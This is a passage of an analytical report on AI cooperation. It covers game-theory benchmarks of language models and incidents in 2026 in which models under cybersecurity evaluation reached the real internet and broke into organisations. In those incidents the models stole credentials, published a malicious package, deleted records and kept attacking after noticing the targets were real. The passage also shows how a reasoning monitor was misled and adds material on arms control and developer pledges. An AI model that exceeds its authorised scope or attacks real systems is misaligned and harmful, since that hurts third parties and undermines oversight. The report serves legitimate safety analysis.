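A player that cared only about its own payoff would cooperate more readily in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash followed this pattern, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more readily in the prisoner's dilemma. One possible reason is how the stories present caution. The instructions for writing the stag hunts describe acting alone as the "safe option", while in many of the prisoner's dilemmas the cooperative choice is the cautious one, such as delaying a release. A model that favours caution would then cooperate in those prisoner's dilemmas but not in the stag hunts.

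The 43 percent of stag hunts that ended badly are weak evidence that the models had bad intentions. The model learns from the story what each outcome is worth, but it usually gets no particular reason to expect its partner to cooperate. With the payoffs from the hold-back agreement, a developer that knows nothing about its partner should also go ahead. The benchmark scores that choice as a failure, even though the model might only need better information about its partner.

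Cobben and colleagues also tried adding assurances to the stories in all six of their games. Across the six models they tested, a mediator's recommendation raised the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62 percent, while a binding contract raised it by only 3. The comparison is biased toward the mediator, because that prompt told the model which action to take, while the contract prompt told it what the other side would do. Much of the 31-point gain may therefore come from models simply following an instruction.

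The contract had a worse effect in Chicken, a game in which each side wants to press on if the other gives way, but both do worst if they collide because neither gives way. When the models learned that the other side had signed a contract to give way, they often pressed on, and collisions rose from 6 to 38 percent. A non-binding message that the other side would give way raised them to 26 percent. An agent with proof that its partner will hold back may therefore take advantage of that partner if the payoffs reward doing so.

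### Wording, model versions and invented stakes

Small changes in a prompt can affect how a model plays more than the game itself does. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

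Cobben and colleagues found that adding explicit payoffs to their prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories reduced the rate of best joint outcomes by 11 points on average. When they presented the prisoner's dilemmas as numbers alone, the models chose mutual defection, the equilibrium, about 91 percent of the time. An agent that cooperates when it reads about patients or power grids may therefore defect when its instructions present the same choice as a payoff table.

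Some models may not be following the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports an audit of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which recalled the rules of the race with 97 percent accuracy but was only 22 percent accurate in updating the state of play after a move and 17 percent accurate in calculating expected payoffs. The audit covered no other model, so it is unclear how much of the other models' play was strategy and how much was a reaction to words like "unsafe".

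Results also go out of date quickly. Providers withdrew two of the fifteen models in GT-HarmBench, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs. Neighbouring versions also differ a good deal, as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do in the stag hunt, so there is little reason to assume that a model's successor will treat its partners in the same way.

The models in these experiments played for imaginary coins or advised imaginary ministers, whereas the students in the laboratory games took home real money and the agents in the incidents of 2026 acted on real computer systems. Cobben and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that the models had recognised a test and adjusted their behaviour, and found them in only 0.34 percent of cases. This is mildly reassuring, but a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its answer.

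A developer that wants to rely on another company's agent would learn more by testing the exact version it will work with, giving that agent the instructions it will receive in deployment and pairing it with the developer's own agent. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever either company updated its model, so the partners would also need to agree to announce updates in advance.

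## Incident reports: AI tests run on a partner's machines

In 2026, AI models taking security tests broke into the computer systems of several real organisations. The developers had expected the test machines to have no internet connection, but the contractor that built the tests had unknowingly left one open. The contractor test at the start of this report presents the same situation without real machines or victims.

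Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first cases on July 30. Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can attack computer systems so it can design safeguards before releasing the models. Some of these tests come from Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses the security risks of AI models. The affected tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden information.

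Irregular wrote the scenarios, named the fictional companies in them and built the network of machines on which the tests ran. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not say which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. It wrote afterwards that this is safe only if the test is properly contained, so the safety of the tests depended on how Irregular had set up the machines.

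Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them had ended in break-ins, at three organisations:

- Four runs hit the same company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- In another run, the model put a harmful package into a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
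- In the last run, the model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic said the models used only basic techniques. In September, it reported a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

### Six assumptions and when somebody checked them

| Assumption | Who held it | Who could have checked it | Evidence available | When somebody checked |
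|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test machines cannot reach the internet | Anthropic and Irregular | Either company | A connection test before the run; network logs | July 23, 2026 |
| The prompt and the machines' settings describe the same test | Anthropic and Irregular | Either company | The prompt and the settings, side by side | After July 23 |
| No real company uses the fictional company's name | Irregular | Irregular, or a developer using the test | Public records of web addresses | When Irregular wrote the test, but it missed the match |
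| Somebody will notice if a model leaves the test | Anthropic and Irregular | Either company | Transcripts and network logs | July 23–24, and August for some transcripts |
| Any system the model can reach is part of the exercise | The models, judging by their written reasoning | The models | Signs that the systems were real | During the runs, with mixed results |
| The July review covered every run with internet access | Anthropic | Anthropic | The full set of transcripts | August |

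The second and fourth rows are inferences from how the companies behaved, since neither company stated those beliefs.

A connection test on one of the affected machines would probably have disproved the first assumption within minutes. Reading transcripts, the written records of what a model did, was a much weaker check because the break-ins were rare. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random, it would have had about a 4 percent chance of picking one of the six. It would have had to read more than 15,000 for an even chance.

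The transcripts were also long. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor's own account from August, the trouble usually began hundreds of turns into a run, and the seven runs Anthropic identified lasted 10 to 34 hours each. A developer with only an hour should therefore check for the open connection that makes an accident possible before searching the transcripts for accidents.

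The last possible safeguard was the model's own response to signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but carried on, treating the company as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

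In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and that the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September, after finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on properly isolated machines, but a developer that relies on a contractor to isolate its tests shouldn't count on the model's judgement as a backup.

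### What the two companies misunderstood

No published account suggests that Anthropic or Irregular wanted an open connection. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the fault before the July review. Irregular was also able to isolate its machines. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, called the fix "very straightforward" in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* and said it took place the same day. He must have meant the day the fault was found, because it had existed since at least January.

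Anthropic could have been right that Irregular was sincere and competent, and the test would still have gone wrong. Anthropic was mistaken about what Irregular had done and, apparently, about how each company understood the set-up.

The published explanations leave some doubt about how the mistake arose. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its partner in one passage and a "misconfiguration" in another. If Irregular misunderstood what Anthropic wanted, it may have set up the machines exactly as it intended, whereas a misconfiguration would mean that it knew what Anthropic wanted but made a technical error. In November, Lahav combined the two explanations, describing a misunderstanding due to an error in setting up the isolation.

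Irregular deliberately allows controlled internet access in some tests, because real attackers use the internet, and its settings vary from test to test. An open connection that was correct for one test could have carried over to another whose prompt ruled out internet access. Irregular has not confirmed this, but the first lesson it lists is that it needs a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, to prevent "future misunderstandings". That supports the view that the companies had no adequate shared record of what the test was supposed to be.

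Whichever explanation is right, nobody compared Anthropic's belief about the machines, as written in the prompt, with the machines' actual settings. That comparison would have exposed either a misunderstanding or a technical error, while further assurances of good faith from Irregular would not have.

### The same fault at four developers

Three other developers had also used Irregular's tests.

| Developer | Break-ins reported | How the developer found out | When it went public |
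|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three incidents, later a fourth | Its own review | July 30 and September |
| OpenAI | One website | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | One company | Irregular told it | August 5, after a press report |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Irregular told it in late July | September 18, after a press report |

The companies' statements point to a common cause. OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access anyway. It also said that Irregular had informed it of related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment". Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular told Gold that this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

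There is less evidence about Google's case. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a vice-president at Google, on how the model got in. It guessed a password in one case and used login details it had found in public in the other two. Her statement doesn't explain why the model had a connection at all. The claim that Google's case had the same cause as the others comes from an Irregular spokesperson in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular is in the best position to know, and Google has not contradicted it in these reports.

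All four developers were therefore exposed to one supplier's fault, like the two contractors in the opening section that shared isolation software. This does not apply to OpenAI's better-known break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI describes the two incidents as separate, although The Irish Times connects Irregular with both.

A second mistake contributed to some of the break-ins. The fictional company had the same name as a real one in four of Anthropic's runs, in OpenAI's case and in one of Google's. Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same real web address, so adding up the developers' figures could count some victims twice.

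Irregular went further and traced all the incidents to "a single evaluation scenario". But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents arose in a different scenario, and its descriptions of them support this. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction matters for preventing a repeat, because choosing a better company name would have prevented some of the break-ins, while closing the connection would have prevented all of them.

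### How much of the blame is Irregular's?

Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours, and Lahav cited time pressure as one cause of the error. The developers that hire Irregular presumably have a large say in those deadlines. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the logs during the runs or reviewed them more thoroughly afterwards.

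Irregular's argument for allowing internet access in some tests is also reasonable, since a model that can't look anything up is a poor stand-in for an attacker who can. Bloomberg notes that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has made the same case.

Irregular's defence of its monitoring is more mixed. It points out that the log of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design, so attack-detection software raises constant alarms. Anthropic found a similar difficulty when it tested its own new monitors on the incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

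But a monitor can notice that a supposedly isolated machine has contacted an outside address without recognising an attack. Anthropic's wider search in August and September began this way, with a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, which Anthropic used Claude to review. That is far too many for people to read, which partly supports Irregular. The search covered many kinds of work besides security tests, however, and a contractor watching one environment that should have no outside traffic has a much easier job. Experts cited in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* also thought monitoring could have revealed the connection in time to stop the tests.

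Irregular's explanation of the name match is harder to accept. Irregular says it checks fictional names against real companies but missed this one through human oversight, and that the real web address was not widely known. It also warns that new addresses appear all the time. Woodward pointed out that these are different causes, and that Irregular's proposal to repeat the check before every run would help only if the real address had appeared after Irregular wrote the test.

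Irregular also gave its August account before Google had said anything publicly about its incidents, which Irregular had reported to Google in late July. Google first commented on September 18. In the account, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made any by then. A reader in August would therefore have concluded that three developers were affected, when Irregular knew of four. Irregular may have been protecting a client's confidence, and another passage of the account refers only to "some of the relevant parties".

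Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer, said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. If his account is accurate, customers either consider the fault fixed or have few alternatives. If they have few alternatives, the fear of losing business would do little to make a contractor more careful next time.

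### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic discovered the January break-in in August, about seven months later. The earliest incident it disclosed in July dated from April, a lag of about three months. Google learned in late July about break-ins that had happened in May.

Anthropic tried to contact the three victim organisations in July. The two it reached hadn't detected anything either, so a developer relying on them to raise the alarm would not have been alerted.

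Observability is usually limited because one company can't see inside another. Here, though, Anthropic had transcripts of its own models' runs and could have read them at any time. It believed the machines were isolated, so it had little reason to read them, much like the confident followers in the games where looking lowers their payoff. The error lasted for months even though Irregular had no motive to exploit Anthropic's confidence.

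On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin its own review on July 23. It found the first signs of trouble that day and had identified three incidents by the next. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. The fault had gone unnoticed since at least January, but OpenAI learned of it less than a week after Anthropic's review began.

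Anthropic could find the fault in its own transcripts, but the developers couldn't see one another's tests, and only Irregular knew who else had used the same environment. Developers that share a contractor therefore depend on it to warn them, but it may hesitate to tell one client about a failure it discovered while working for another.

Public disclosure also alerted developers to the problem. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic would probably have found its own incidents later, or not at all. Google decided it didn't need to disclose its case publicly because the model had stopped and caused no damage. Google made sure the three companies knew, and Irregular had already warned the other developers, so its silence probably did them little harm. Silence would be a bad general policy, however, because a break-in that does no damage can reveal the same fault as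 one that does.

A test by AISI in the same month shows detection can be much faster. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and some of them went beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. According to OpenAI, the test started on July 25, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. AISI had a reason to watch the traffic because it knew the connection was open, whereas Irregular and its customers thought theirs was closed. AISI took another six days to tell OpenAI, so even a tester that notices a problem quickly may leave its partner uninformed for days.

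### What could still be undone

Anthropic stopped all its security tests on July 23, and Irregular closed the connection within a day. These steps prevented further break-ins but did nothing about earlier ones.

The software library's security systems removed the harmful package after about an hour, but the 15 systems had already run it. A company can replace leaked login details, but it can't take back data that somebody else has copied. Anthropic added in September that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which its July post had mentioned. Those records can be restored only if a copy exists. Meta's model reportedly made changes inside the system it broke into, and nobody can reverse them without knowing what they were.

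The long delay in detection made all of this worse, because an organisation broken into in January had no reason to change a password or close a security gap until it heard from Anthropic in August or later. Anthropic couldn't at first reach one of the three organisations from the July disclosure, so that organisation heard later than the other two, but by September Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

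Correcting the set-up before a test begins takes a few minutes and harms nobody. Once the model is running, the developer can still stop it but may not be able to reverse what it has done. This differs from the laboratory games in which players could safely revise their choices until the round ended. A developer that plans to correct a contractor's mistakes as they come up has to find them before the model encounters them.

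### How much the incident reports can establish

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the companies involved, all of which have reputations to protect. Anthropic's reports deserve some extra trust because the second was less flattering than the first. In it, the company added an incident, admitted that its original search had missed transcripts, and judged the models' behaviour more harshly. But these corrections also show that a careful company's first account, published a week after it began looking, was wrong on important points.

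Irregular's account is harder to assess. It gives no total number of incidents, and Woodward complained that an outside reader could not disprove anything in it. In November, Bloomberg still reported that Lahav had disclosed few technical details. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. METR's November 5 report on Anthropic was separate work on AI-assisted research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

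Each developer learned of the incidents because somebody searched old records or passed on the results of such a search, and a wider search by Anthropic found another case. Developers that never searched would have nothing to report, even if similar incidents had occurred. The four known cases all involve the same contractor, so they are weak evidence of how carefully other contractors isolate their machines.

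Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Both figures count only break-ins. Nobody has published the number of runs that took place on wrongly connected machines, which could be many times larger because a model may complete its exercise without using the connection.

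A developer deciding whether to trust a contractor's word needs to know how often environments the contractor calls isolated really are. If Irregular's customers had ten such environments and one was open, the assumption of isolation would be wrong for 10 percent of them, even if only one run in 20,000 ended in a break-in. Contractors could measure this by testing the connection in every environment they describe as isolated, and could publish how many passed and how many failed.

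## The record of promises between states and between AI developers

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular stood to gain from the open connection. Rival states that promise each other to give up a weapon are in a harder position, because each might gain by secretly keeping it. AI developers that promise to slow down face a similar temptation. Three arms-control agreements from the Cold War differ in what each side could see and how quickly it could resume what it had given up.

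### Three arms-control agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins as weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had unilaterally given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

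Outsiders got one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Western experts couldn't agree whether to believe them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, when the director of one of the programme's institutes defected to Britain.

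The lack of inspections hid good behaviour too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly developing biological weapons too until he toured their sites in December 1991. Alibek had an obvious interest in saying so, and it is unclear how many of his superiors shared the belief. If some did, the United States had kept its word for two decades without reassuring some of the people it most needed to.

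The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 rested on conditional promises. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union kept testing. The talks opened on October 31, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in early November before stopping. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would still hold off testing for the time being. If the American response had been automatic, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

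Distant instruments could detect a large atmospheric explosion within days, but preparations for one were easy to hide. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Dozens more followed in the next two months. The United States managed an underground test within two weeks but didn't begin its own atmospheric series until April 1962. It had learned of the Soviet decision at once, but the Soviet Union still gained almost eight months because nobody had seen it preparing.

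It is not clear that the Soviet Union broke a promise. Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing from the end of 1959. The Soviet Union had said that it wouldn't test unless the Western powers did, and France, an American ally that had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Whether France counted as one of "the Western powers" is open to argument.

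The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side told the other where its missiles were. Inspectors counted them, watched their destruction and could return at short notice. Each side also stationed up to thirty inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20, so a satellite photograph would not have shown which missile the plant was making. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

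The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. Inspections may not explain why the treaty worked better before 2001 than after, because inspectors who visit the sites on a list might well have missed a new missile at a site that wasn't on it.

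| Agreement | What each side could see | How fast a side could reverse course | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing inside the other's laboratories | Quickly, using civilian plants | The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for 14 years |
| Test moratorium | Large tests within days, preparations hardly at all | In days, if it had prepared | Nearly three years without tests by the three parties, then a surprise |
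| INF Treaty | Listed sites, the destruction of missiles, one plant on each side | In years, after destroying its missiles | Full destruction, then a dispute after inspections ended |

### Why the successes are hard to learn from

Governments mostly sign the agreements they expect to be able to police, so the apparent pattern in these cases, that inspected promises hold and uninspected ones fail, may partly reflect which agreements were signed. The 1963 test ban treaty, for example, covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which outsiders could detect. It left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

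Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that many possible agreements never come about because states fear that thorough inspections would reveal their secrets. Anyone who looks only at signed treaties will therefore overestimate how well inspection would work for a technology that is harder to inspect.

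The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections partly because its main sponsors doubted that biological weapons were of much military use. A government that thinks it would lose little if a partner cheated has less reason to insist on checks, but few governments think that about advanced AI.

Three cases are too few to show how often inspection works, but they show some ways a promise can go wrong. A party may comply and get no credit for it, prepare to abandon the agreement while visibly complying, or find a reason to leave in a non-signatory's conduct.

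### What the early AI pledges asked for

AI companies have chosen their promises in almost the opposite way. Signing one requires little of a company, so companies have signed many that nobody could police.

In July 2023, seven AI developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. No company's commitments depended on what the other companies did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

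A company that scored zero in this study had published no evidence that it protected its model weights, but it may still have protected them. Security teams have good reasons not to disclose their defences. The scores therefore measure what outsiders can see better than they measure compliance. A rival that wanted to rely on these commitments would have had to guess whether the company was keeping the one most relevant to theft.

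At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the same promise can allow different levels of risk at different companies. The reporting duties were also ambiguous. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its promise.

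### Clauses that look over the fence

Some developers' safety policies allow them to change their own requirements in response to what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision, which also applied if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability.

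A sensible argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous system is already on the market, a careful developer that holds back an equally dangerous one loses customers and prevents little harm. The argument is weaker when the second system would give attackers something the first doesn't, or when the first developer might still withdraw its product.

Outsiders can't fully verify whether the trigger has occurred. They can see that a rival has released a system, but they can only partly test its safeguards and can't see how the rival monitors misuse. The developer that decides whether the trigger has occurred is also the one that would benefit from relaxing its own rules. A false belief that one company has cut corners could then lead a second company to actually cut them.

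Anthropic changed its position more fundamentally in February 2026. Under its 2023 policy, it would pause training if its safety measures weren't ready, whatever anyone else was doing. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new promise may honestly describe what the company would have done anyway, and an honest conditional promise is more useful to partners than an unconditional one that its maker would break under pressure. But the condition is an odd one for partners to work with. According to Semafor, it depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, so a careful rival that kept pace would give Anthropic no more reason to pause than a reckless one. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead by guessing what others have built but not yet released. It needed no partner's consent to make the change, and any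 company that had been relying on the old promise learned from the announcement that it was gone.

### What developers offered each other in 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a slower pace of AI development if others slowed too. Hassabis said slowing down would take coordination. Amodei named geopolitical rivals as the obstacle. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the matter would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Neither said what would count as everyone slowing, or by what date he would follow.

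In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but made no promises themselves. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, and the vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because they considered a planned approach better than panic.

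John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing such a loose statement, writing that it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown can't tell how many colleagues at rival companies agree. A public list lets everyone see this at once, without the endless confirmations of Rubinstein's e-mail game. But the list only shows attitudes, and most signatories don't decide when their employers train the next model.

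In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei set out three steps that depend on other parties to different degrees. In the first, Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need the other companies in democratic countries, and some of this would need government support. The third would need authoritarian governments as well. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to making any later pacing promise verifiable, so the first step, which needed no partner, was meant to make the other two possible.

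### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. A few days later, an OpenAI executive said the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026).

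The agreement was more limited than it looked, because neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Amodei had asked for slower improvement in what models can do. A company that followed Musk's version could improve its models at full speed while rivals saw only a lull in releases. This is how a firm builds a secret lead in the economists' model with hidden progress.

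Governments were less welcoming. Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". China's reaction is understandable, because the proposal to slow down together came alongside proposals to keep China behind. Anthropic had argued in *2028* (2026), its paper on competition with China, that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, and Amodei combined his call for pacing with support for stricter controls on chip exports.

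American antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors that agree to limit what they produce look like a cartel. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found concern inside the labs that working with competitors could attract regulators, and quoted Anthropic's request for official guidance on what is allowed. State legislators nevertheless called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). As long as the law is unclear, developers have a reason to stick to parallel public statements, which are legally safer than a contract but much vaguer.

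### From statements to deadlines

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Companies that sign are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

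The accord contains no limit on speed, so a company could satisfy every clause while racing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two clean audits might rest on very different amounts of work. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that when officials met the signatories on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge what the auditor was able to see.

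Also in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on a continuing dialogue. Reuters reported that Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither government has promised to slow AI development. The channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but each side decides what to report. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to hide the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, and a state that lost control of a secret AI project would have similar reasons to hide it.

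A declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two of the companies that supported pacing in September are therefore bound by different documents from their closest competitor, Google.

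### What Anthropic did alone

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Anthropic was already taking some steps without waiting for a law, including the 14-day waiting period and the delay to its next model. Amodei wants the law to require a longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic moved the model's pre-training from November to January so that it had time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than a hundred to follow.

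The gap between 14 and 60 days is a rough measure of how much restraint Anthropic is prepared to show alone and how much only if others do the same. It is rough because the company might extend its trial.

Rivals would also have trouble confirming the delay. They never saw the November schedule, so they can't tell whether the company gave up six weeks of training or announced a delay that would have happened anyway. An evaluator inside Anthropic could settle this. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the labs have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty between states.

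| Promise | Condition | Who can see compliance | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | None | Outsiders, where a company publishes evidence | A company can stop complying |
| Rival-release clauses | A rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards | Partly the public | The developer decides; OpenAI promised to announce it |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | A significant lead over competitors | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic can rewrite it |
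| Davos statements | Others slow down too | Nobody, without an agreed measure | The speaker can change his mind |
| Embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators | A company can narrow their access |
| White House accord | None | An auditor the company hires, and its board | A company can leave without legal penalty |
| Delay and waiting period, November 2026 | None | Anthropic and any evaluators it lets see the schedule | Anthropic can end either |

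### Moving together, or pointing at each other

A developer's conditional promise, such as "we will slow down if you do", may remove its rivals' fear of slowing down alone, so that once enough developers have made it, they can all slow down. Or it may just let each company look responsible while using the others' behaviour as an excuse to do nothing.

The best support for the hopeful reading is the speed of the replies in September. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI matched the commitment almost at once. But Anthropic's offer was unconditional, so OpenAI was in the position of a stag hunt player who can see the other's move before choosing. The the step they agreed to also doesn't slow anyone down very much.

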